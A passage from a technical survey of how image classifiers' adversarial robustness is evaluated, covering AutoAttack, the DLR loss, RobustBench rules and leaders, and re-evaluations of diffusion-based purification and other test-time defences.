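Their own attack doesn't use a combined loss at all. They ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get a confident adversarial example x′, then looked at mixtures of it and the original image x:

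x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

Every mixture is within the budget, because it differs from the original only α times as much as x′ does. Often, one of the mixtures is stable under noise but still close enough to the boundary. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of α took several minutes per image and sometimes missed that mixture, because the right α could be smaller than 0.0001.

A binary search is faster. Suppose the noise check passes when α is above 0.3 and the step check passes when it is below 0.4. The attacker first tries 0.5, which passes the noise check but is too far from the boundary to pass the step check. The attacker then moves back towards the original image and tries 0.25, which is too close to the boundary to pass the noise check. The next value, 0.375, passes both. If an image fails both checks, the attacker makes a new x′ and starts again. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10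 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

### EMPIR: an inconsistent loss that worked

EMPIR combines three networks that store their numbers with different precision and returns the label that most of them choose. In the CIFAR-10 version, one network uses full precision and the other two use two or four bits for their weights and two for their activations. Its designers measured 13.5% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1.

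Tramèr and colleagues began with the simplest loss they could think of, the cross-entropy of the three networks' averaged probabilities, and ran PGD on it. They knew this loss was inconsistent. Suppose one network gives a wrong class a probability of 1, and the other two give it 0.45 and the right class 0.55. The wrong class then has the higher average (about 0.63), but the right class wins the vote by two to one. An attack could also raise the average by increasing the wrong class's probability on a network it has already fooled, which gains no votes.

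They tried this loss anyway before designing a better one, and 100 steps reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of only 0.031. The inconsistency did not matter, because they tested the finished images on the real majority vote, where a wrong label counts as a success whichever loss the attack used. If accuracy had stayed at 40%, they would have needed a consistent loss to find out whether the ensemble was robust or the attack had failed because of its loss.

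## How far can a standard set of attacks replace tailored ones?

Tailoring an attack takes an expert who reads the paper, studies the code and tries several losses, and the result usually fits only one defence. Croce and Hein found that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 evaluation guidelines could test their defences badly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without fresh tuning each time. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks meant to let anyone test almost any classifier without choosing settings. Two are new versions of PGD that correct problems with the ordinary version's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss.

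### A step size that adjusts itself

With a fixed step size, PGD can step back and forth over a peak in the loss without reaching it. Suppose an attacker may change a pixel by up to 0.1 and the loss has a peak at a change of 0.03. Steps of 0.025 take the change from 0 to 0.025, then to 0.05, then back to 0.025, and so on. Much smaller steps would get closer to this peak, but they might never reach a higher one further away. Ordinary PGD also uses the same step size whether it runs for 20 steps or 1,000, and it does not adjust that size when the loss stops rising.

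Auto-PGD begins with very large steps and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Set the step size to 2ε, twice the budget.
2. Work out where an ordinary sign step, clipped to the permitted region, would lead. Move 0.75 of the way there, add 0.25 times the previous move, and clip again.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
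4. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
5. After halving it, continue from the recorded best point.

The weights in the second step give the attack momentum, which lets it test points inside the permitted region as well as its corners. Suppose the budget is eight colour levels and the first iteration raises a pixel by all eight. If the gradient then changes sign, ordinary PGD with the same step size would move the pixel to −8, while Auto-PGD would move it to 8 + 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −2.

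The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals let the attack explore, and the shorter later ones let it close in on a peak.

Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which at step 22 means 16 or fewer. The second is that the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. This catches cycles that the first condition would miss. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and drops back on the fourth, exactly 75% of the steps raise it, but the attack makes no progress.

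Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, made from three fixed step sizes with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The comparison is demanding because a tester would have to run all six versions to know which was best. The models on which Auto-PGD did worse were mostly those where steps of 2ε worked best for ordinary PGD. Croce and Hein suspect that these models have gradients too poor to follow, so jumping between corners of the allowed region works better, as a form of informed random search.

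### Why a confident classifier has almost no gradient

The second fault lies in the loss. If the correct class is y, the cross-entropy is

−log p_y = −z_y + log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) )

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is the probability pᵢ. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + the sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

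The attack follows a gradient that lowers the correct logit and raises the others, with weights set by the predicted probabilities. The weights on the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, which is also the size of the weight on the correct class. As the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class, 1 − p_y approaches zero, and so does the whole gradient.

If four classes have logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, its probability p_y is 0.862. The four weights are −0.138, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, which give an attacker a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the wrong classes' probabilities too small for single precision, and p_y rounds to exactly 1. All four weights are then zero, and PGD does not move.

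Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits, which cannot change any predicted label, gave a much more accurate measurement. With cross-entropy and undivided logits, even Auto-PGD reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. The four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their test had evidently avoided the problem.

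### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A tester could look for the right divisor for each network, but that would be one more setting to get wrong. The margin loss, which subtracts the correct logit from the largest wrong one, avoids the saturation. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, though, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Croce and Hein's alternative is the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss:

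DLR = −(z_y − the largest wrong logit) / (the largest logit − the third-largest logit)

For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is right, and it is positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

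The denominator also steers the attack towards images where one wrong class's logit is close to the correct class's and the rest are far below. Raising the second logit from 3 to 4 improves the loss from −0.5 to −0.25. Raising the third logit from 1 to 3 instead worsens the loss from −0.5 to −1, even though the correct class's lead is unchanged.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

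−(z_y − z_t) / (the largest logit − the average of the third- and fourth-largest)

The denominator has to change because the original would make the loss −1 on every correctly classified image where t had the third-largest logit, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

Average robust accuracy over the 43 models shows how much each repair contributed. The fixed-step column uses PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

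| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by four to five and a half points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses perform similarly on average, but on individual models the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. The choice of loss hardly mattered on models trained for an ℓ2 budget.

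### Two attacks that fail in different places

Better versions of PGD still need a gradient that leads somewhere. Croce and Hein therefore added two existing attacks that work differently.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and computes the smallest change that reaches it. In the two-pixel model from earlier, the margin is 0.30 and the weights are 2 and −3, so the boundary is 0.30/(2 + 3) = 0.06 away in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.30/√13, or about 0.083, in the ℓ2 norm. A deep network's boundary is curved, so FAB must repeat the calculation. It uses the gradients of the logits, which do not shrink when the softmax saturates.

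Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, checks the network's scores, and keeps the change if it helped. The squares get smaller as the search continues. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained against PGD, Square Attack left 53.10% accuracy, while each of the other three attacks left less than 45%. Square Attack is weaker than gradient-based attacks when the gradients are good, so it is mainly useful for testing networks whose gradients are poor.

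On all nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's main test, Square Attack, a black-box attack, did at least as well as any of the three gradient attacks. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 90.57%, so a test with gradient attacks alone would have overstated robustness. A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is one of the warning signs of masked gradients.

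AutoAttack runs its four parts in this order, passing on only the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes
3. FAB, 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes
4. Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Outside MNIST, targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss did better than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 models. On Kim and Wang's network, it lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

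### What the fixed set found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers, nearly all published at leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, but the original evaluation had used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

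They adapted the set slightly for defences with random components. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because its images lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. In seven of nine such tests, accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

None of AutoAttack's four attacks would have been enough on its own. On the Max-Mahalanobis defence, which gives each class a fixed centre, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with DLR left 0%. FAB did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any image. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, coming within 12 percentage points of the best attack on every model, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

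These results are strong evidence that many published figures were too high, but they do not show how accurate AutoAttack's own figures were. One MNIST network in the test can be used to check them, because its designers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it was at most 0.64 points too high. The small gap is reassuring, but networks built so that their robustness can be proved are probably easier to measure than most.

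### Standard and tailored attacks on the same defences

Another check is to compare AutoAttack with the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, designed for particular defences. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis | 0% | below 0.5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |
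| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.5% | 0.16% |
| "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" | 61.8% | 10.9% |

The budgets match closely except for Ensemble Diversity, where AutoAttack used 0.02 and the tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0% with 0.01. The small differences for ME-Net mean little, because the teams may have tested different copies of the model.

On the first four rows, a tester could have learned nearly everything the tailored attack revealed by running AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues had to work out that the Max-Mahalanobis logits were saturating the softmax and then design a loss around the class centres. The DLR loss avoids the saturation problem even if the tester hasn't diagnosed it.

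The last two rows are serious failures. Both defences make the loss jagged, so a gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood. Against k-Winners-Take-All, part of the problem was that AutoAttack stopped too soon. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8% on a sample of 500 images. The tailored attack used about two million evaluations per image, 400 times as many as Square Attack makes in the standard set. Against "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", the largest gain came from removing one component during the attack. A fixed set cannot do that, because someone has to identify the component first.

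### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which runs the same attack at the same budget on every model. The budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm, and on ImageNet it is 4/255 under ℓ∞. The organisers repeat the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the designers' numbers. Designers must publish a paper and share the trained network, although the benchmark also accepts temporary entries without a paper and marks them as unverified.

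RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on them, and BPDA needs a substitute chosen for each case.
- Classifiers that behave randomly. Averaging gradients often works but may not be enough, and robust accuracy itself has a different definition for them.
- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because differentiating through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

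These are almost exactly the three kinds of obfuscated gradient Athalye and colleagues described in 2018: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test works across them. They prefer reliable figures for some defences to unreliable figures for all, and say they will relax the rules if better tests appear.

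So the benchmark's claim is only that tailored attacks are mostly unnecessary once the defences most likely to need them are excluded, not that a standard test can replace them in general. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" adds random noise, which the rules exclude, so AutoAttack's failure on it is not evidence against this claim. But k-Winners-Take-All satisfied all three rules, since it is deterministic, has usable gradients in general and runs no loop, and AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness by 18 points.

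Because of that case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack, which now flags a result if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack had lowered it by more than 10 points, so the warning would have been right. The organisers then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. This removed most of the error but still left accuracy about seven points above the 0.16% that the tailored attack reached.

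The leaderboard also has a column for the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has achieved, and anybody may submit a new attack. The RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as "complementary". An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside researchers to test the defences it listed, and too few of them did. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, so each one has faced at least one reasonably strong attack.

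### The leading entries

These leaders come from the model tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the benchmark's software. The tables are from the April 2025 release, which was still the latest in September 2025 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages.

| Test | Leading method | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training scaled up using scaling laws (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
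| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Adversarial training with images from a diffusion model (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | The same | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MIMIR: pre-training on partly hidden images, then adversarial training (first posted 2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

All three methods build on adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 test had 59.53% robust accuracy at 8/255, so the record rose by about 14 points in four years. The main drawback of adversarial training used to be lower accuracy on unaltered images, but the leader is only about one point below an ordinary network on these. An attacker can still fool the leader on more than a quarter of images with changes that people can hardly see.

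Small differences in rank mean little. For example, MIMIR leads the next ImageNet entry by 0.12 percentage points. That is a difference of six images if the evaluation uses 5,000, as the example in the software's instructions does.

Several leaderboard scores have fallen after stronger tests. The drop was small for MixedNUTS, which combines a very accurate classifier with a robust one. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a 2024 copy of the leaderboard that lists MixedNUTS at 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

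MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. The 2024 MeanSparse paper reported that this raised the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. The 2025 tables give the modified network 68.94%, about two points less than the same network without the modification. All six MeanSparse networks in the tables have lower robust accuracy than their unmodified counterparts. Because the operation flattens small variations, it has zero slope over part of its range. It could easily have weakened AutoAttack's gradients and so produced the apparent one-point gain without making the network any safer.

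### Does everyone run the same test?

AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

Fixed settings matter because choosing an attack is error-prone. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It put them all through the same test, whereas papers that introduce a new attack usually show it beating older ones with different settings and different numbers of calls to the model. Very few attacks outperformed the rest, and bugs stopped many from finding better solutions or from running at all. A defender who picks an attack from a library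 may therefore get a weak or broken one, even if the original paper was sound.

Researchers also change the fixed test. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images and leaves out FAB, an attack that posed no threat to the models tested. The paper reports that its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, both for its own models and for those it compares them with. Comparisons within the paper are therefore fair, but its scores are not directly comparable with RobustBench's.

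A tester who drops FAB because it doesn't help on sound defences also loses it in the cases where it would be useful. In Croce and Hein's results, FAB added almost nothing on ordinary adversarially trained networks. But it was the strongest of the four attacks on two networks by Wang and Zhang, reducing their robust accuracy to 31.19% and 29.10%. Wang and Zhang had claimed about 59% and 67%, and the cross-entropy attack had left 59.09% and 69.62%.

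### One budget, one norm

Even a perfect version of AutoAttack would measure a model's accuracy under attack only at the chosen budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for measuring the whole curve of accuracy against budget, by combining attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Suppose attack A fools a model on three images with changes of 6, 10 and 12 colour levels, and attack B needs 9, 7 and 12 on the same images. The smallest known changes are then 6, 7 and 12, which give the accuracy under both attacks together at every budget. FAB already looks for the smallest successful change, but AutoAttack only checks whether the change FAB finds is within the budget ε.

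Other researchers have kept the single budget and varied the attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* describes Adaptive-AA, which automatically tunes the settings of AutoAttack's parts, and AutoAE, which divides a fixed number of steps among several attacks. Both are somewhat more complex than AutoAttack but provide a stronger test.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench models, with published accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms at several budgets each. It also screens models for masked gradients before the main attack, partly by checking whether the gap between white-box and black-box results exceeds 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the threshold seems far too loose. Square Attack beat the best single gradient attack on k-Winners-Take-All by about 12 points, so that defence would have passed this check.

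Performance within one budget is also a poor guide to performance under other kinds of change. In an example that Croce and colleagues give with the software, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 74.4% accurate on images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks score between 22% and 39%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the corruptions in the same collection. But a user who took the leaderboard as a general ranking of safety would choose a less accurate network for foggy images.

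### When the test becomes the target

A fixed test is most accurate on defences whose designers did not have it in mind. Once designers know which four attacks AutoAttack runs, they can improve their score by making those attacks fail. A designer might, in good faith, train 20 variants of a defence, run AutoAttack on each and publish the one with the best result. If AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some variants more than others, this procedure favours the ones it overestimates most, even if all 20 are equally robust. Croce and colleagues foresaw this kind of overadaptation and gave it as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks.

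The best known accuracies on the leaderboard only partly address the problem. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in the benchmark's paper, adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered accuracy by no more than 0.06 points. Because MultiTargeted is a strong attack on conventional adversarially trained networks, this is good evidence that AutoAttack measures their robustness well. It would be weaker evidence for a network with an unusual component, since MultiTargeted is another version of PGD and would run into the same obstacles. If an entry's accuracy has never fallen, the network may be robust, or nobody may have tried hard enough to break it.

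Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and the evidence since then supports that. Failing it is close to conclusive evidence against a defence, because each successful attack produces an image within the budget that the model gets wrong. Passing it is stronger evidence for some defences than for others. For an ordinary network with adversarial training, tailored attacks have rarely lowered robust accuracy by more than a fraction of a percentage point below AutoAttack's result. For a defence that adds a new operation, as MeanSparse does, the tester should at least attack the network with that operation removed or replaced, and check the resulting images on the real model.

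Standard tests have made the least progress on defences that do something different for every input. RobustBench excludes many defences that clean each image, or adjust the network to it, before making a prediction, because its rules restrict randomness and optimisation loops. Croce and colleagues list a standard test for defences that adapt at prediction time as possible future work.

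## How are defences that clean or adapt to each input tested?

An ordinary classifier runs the same fixed computation on every image. Some defences do extra computation for each image at prediction time, often a small optimisation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides these defences into two kinds. Input purification changes the image and gives the cleaned copy to an unchanged classifier, as PixelDefend does. Model adaptation changes the classifier to suit the image, for instance by adjusting its weights or internal signals.

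Attacking either kind takes a lot of computation. If a defence runs a large network 100 times for one image, the attacker has to store the results of every run for the backward pass. That takes about 100 times the memory of a single run, which is often more than a graphics processor has. The gradient can also vanish or explode over so many steps. Many of these defences also use random numbers. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives these three problems as the reason AutoAttack fails on purifiers built from diffusion models.

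### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses one to clean images. It first mixes the image x with random noise η:

√a · x + √(1 − a) · η

where a starts at 1 and falls as more noise goes in. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain the reasoning. Enough noise makes an altered image and its original hard to tell apart, so the model should restore both to similar pictures. But too much noise erases the content of the picture too.

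With Lee and Kim's noise schedule, 100 steps add noise of about 40 colour levels per value, five times the usual perturbation budget of eight. The perturbation can still affect the score despite this noise, because its direction is chosen to change the score, while the noise's direction is random. In the linear model from earlier, with 3,072 weights of 0.01, this noise typically shifts the score by 0.09, while a perturbation of eight levels can shift it by 0.96.

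An attacker can get a gradient through the denoising in several ways:

- Recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, stores only the image after each denoising step. On the way back, the software reruns one step at a time from its stored image, uses the results and discards them. The gradient is exact, and the price is roughly one extra run of the purifier.
- The adjoint method treats the denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
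- A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that an ordinary gradient fits in memory.
- BPDA with the identity skips the purifier on the backward pass.

Because the noise is random, attackers usually average any of these gradients over several draws (EOT).

### DiffPure under stronger tests

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later experiments showed that this figure was too high. Besides Lee and Kim's, the main re-evaluations are *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). All the results in the table use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

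| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | An image counts as broken if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure paper | Adjoint | AutoAttack | One draw fails | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | One draw fails | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | One draw fails | 46.84% |
| *DiffHammer* | Approximate | Its own, 10 draws | Any of ten draws fails | 22.66% |
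| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | Any of ten draws fails | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | The majority vote of ten is wrong | 39.45% |

Lee and Kim's two rows differ only in the gradient, so a better gradient accounts for the whole drop of 27.5 points. They recommend PGD with averaged gradients for these defences because BPDA would have left 81.45% accuracy and AutoAttack left 63.60%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also chooses PGD with averaged gradients, and notes that AutoAttack's version for random defences was sometimes weaker on purifiers than the standard version. *ADBM* (2024) used recomputation and many draws, and measured between 41% and 46% accuracy for DiffPure with either 100 or ten denoising steps.

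The further fall to 17% comes partly from the scoring. With the same attack and gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% accuracy when the defence took a majority vote over ten cleaned copies, and 17.19% when one mislabelled copy counted as a failure. The stricter rule is appropriate for an attacker who can resubmit images, but it is very strict here because the test draws ten new copies after every attack step. Over 100 steps, an image can face 1,000 draws. If DiffPure mislabels an image on only 0.2% of draws, there is still an 86% chance of at least one failure in 1,000. The 89.06% accuracy on unaltered images was measured with only ten draws, so the gap between 89% and 17% overstates the perturbation's effect.

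Faulty gradient code was the other cause. In *DiffHammer*'s tests under the any-of-ten rule, PGD with supposedly exact gradients left robust accuracy at 36.91%. BPDA lowered it further, to 32.81%, although its crude approximation should not beat an exact gradient. Kassis and colleagues found several mistakes in earlier implementations. A popular solver rounded its time steps, so the backward pass could call the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. Standard attack software also processed random draws one at a time, which was so slow that testers used too few of them.

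The two teams disagree about whether attackers should average over all the draws. Suppose that raising a pixel would cause an error on 30% of draws but make the label safer on the other 70%. Following the average gradient may lead the attacker to lower the pixel, even though raising it would soon cause an error. *DiffHammer* therefore concentrates on the draws where the purifier is vulnerable, and it reports good results within 10 to 30 steps.

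Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients and concluded that it was no better than the standard attack. Under majority voting, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images out of 256. It did clearly worse than the standard attack on GDMP, a related purifier. But when one misclassified draw was enough for the attack to succeed, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16%, seven points lower than the standard attack did. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to chance. Another explanation is that searching for vulnerable draws helps when the attacker needs only one success but not when the attacker needs a majority, although it gave no advantage on GDMP under either rule.

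Kassis and colleagues also dispute the theory behind purification, which assumes that a diffusion model returns a natural-looking image whatever it receives. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker can use exact gradients through it to steer the cleaned image towards a wrong class. They prove that an ordinary gradient attack optimises the purifier's entire range of outputs in this way. The proof shows why the theoretical guarantee fails, but not how far an attacker can get within a given budget.

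The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default. The original attack therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. With the missing derivatives and 128 draws, Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to 2.73% under the any-failure rule and 25.78% under majority voting, which is worse than DiffPure.

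A low-frequency attack was designed to defeat majority voting. It changes neighbouring pixels together so that random noise does not remove the change. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with 128 draws, and to 0% on ImageNet. The attack limits a learned measure of visual difference instead of the change to each pixel, so its images may exceed 8/255 and do not refute a claim made for that budget. *TARO* (2026) applied the attack with 20 draws to two standard diffusion purifiers and measured 0.0% accuracy for both. It proposes another purifier and reports that it is much more robust, including against images made to fool a DiffPure variant. That last test is easy to pass because the images were not made to fool the new purifier.

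### Cleaning by compression

Compressing and reconstructing an image also discards fine detail, and is much faster than diffusion. Räber and colleagues found that Lee and Kim's own diffusion defence took over an hour to process 100 images, while the CRDR compressor took 1.5 seconds.

The Hyperprior compressor resists white-box PGD only because it masks its gradient, and BPDA breaks it. Even an attacker who ignored the compressor and attacked only the classifier did far better than white-box PGD, reducing ImageNet accuracy at 8/255 from 78.7% to 27.2%.

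Compressors that fill in realistic detail did better. Räber and colleagues argue that this detail hides the perturbation and keeps the image similar to those the classifier was trained on. After 400 PGD steps at 4/255, accuracy with CRDR was 19.2% on its realistic setting and 7.7% on its less realistic one. Some of that gap existed before the attack, since accuracy on unaltered images was 62% with the realistic setting and 46% with the other. But the realistic setting also kept a larger share of its original accuracy, about a third compared with a sixth.

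The benefit disappeared on classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for all eleven. The model that was most accurate at 4/255 without CRDR dropped from 70.7% to 66.8%.

At a perturbation size of 16/255, attacks through the trained imitation sometimes beat attacks through the compressor's true gradient. On realistic CRDR, accuracy fell to 8.0% with the imitation and 13.9% with the true gradient. Räber and colleagues suggest that such large perturbations take the image outside the range the compressor learned from, where its gradient is less informative. An imitation that responds more smoothly could then give the attacker a better direction.

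For CRDR, the imitation's advantage at 16/255 probably came from running more steps. The attack with the imitation ran for 100 steps and the attack with the true gradient for ten. In a separate test on 5,000 images, 100 steps with the true gradient left only 2.5%. Extra steps don't explain the advantage for Hyperprior, because 400 steps with the true gradient still left 77.8%.

One defence that cleans its inputs compresses each image with JPEG 50 times in a row. A PGD attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds left the model with 67.9% accuracy. When the attacker instead computed gradients through a single round and tested the resulting images on the full defence, accuracy fell to 7.1%.

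### Does the defence improve on its base model?

A purifier may sit in front of a classifier that was already robust, so a tester needs to know how robust the classifier is on its own. Croce and colleagues compared nine defences with their underlying classifiers on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 unless the table lists another value.

| Defence | What it changes | Slowdown | Reported | Measured | Base model alone |
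|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Model | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control (2/255) | Model | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | Input | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | Input | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP | Input | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Input | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | Input | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | Input | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
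| ADP | Input | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine reported figures were too high. Five of the base models were already robust, and none of those five gained from its defence. Four of them did worse, most clearly the one with AID-purifier, which lost 5.5 points. The other three lost between one and two points, which is good evidence that the defences do not help but weaker evidence that they do harm.

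A purifier can do harm because it also changes the image. HD can shift each colour value by up to eight levels, the same limit the attacker has. The classifier can therefore receive an image with colour values 16 levels away from the original, twice the distance it was trained to withstand.

Several of the original tests counted unaltered images as adversarial examples. The test of SODEF, which adds a layer that settles towards a stable state, used AutoAttack to make adversarial examples for the base model and then ran them through the full defence. But AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails. It failed on more than half of the images, so most of the supposed adversarial examples contained no perturbation. When Croce and colleagues instead used the highest-loss version of each image, even if it had not fooled the base model, SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

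The anti-adversary defence could be judged from its design alone. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already gives. This can't correct a wrong label, so any apparent gain in robustness must come from flattening the loss. An attack that uses only the predicted labels reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

Closed-loop control optimises a new set of offsets for each image and adds them to the signals in each layer of the model. Its designers thought that computing gradients through this optimisation was too difficult. Croce and colleagues ran the defence to obtain the offsets, treated them as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass only. With this gradient, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 9.5% instead of 34.5%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

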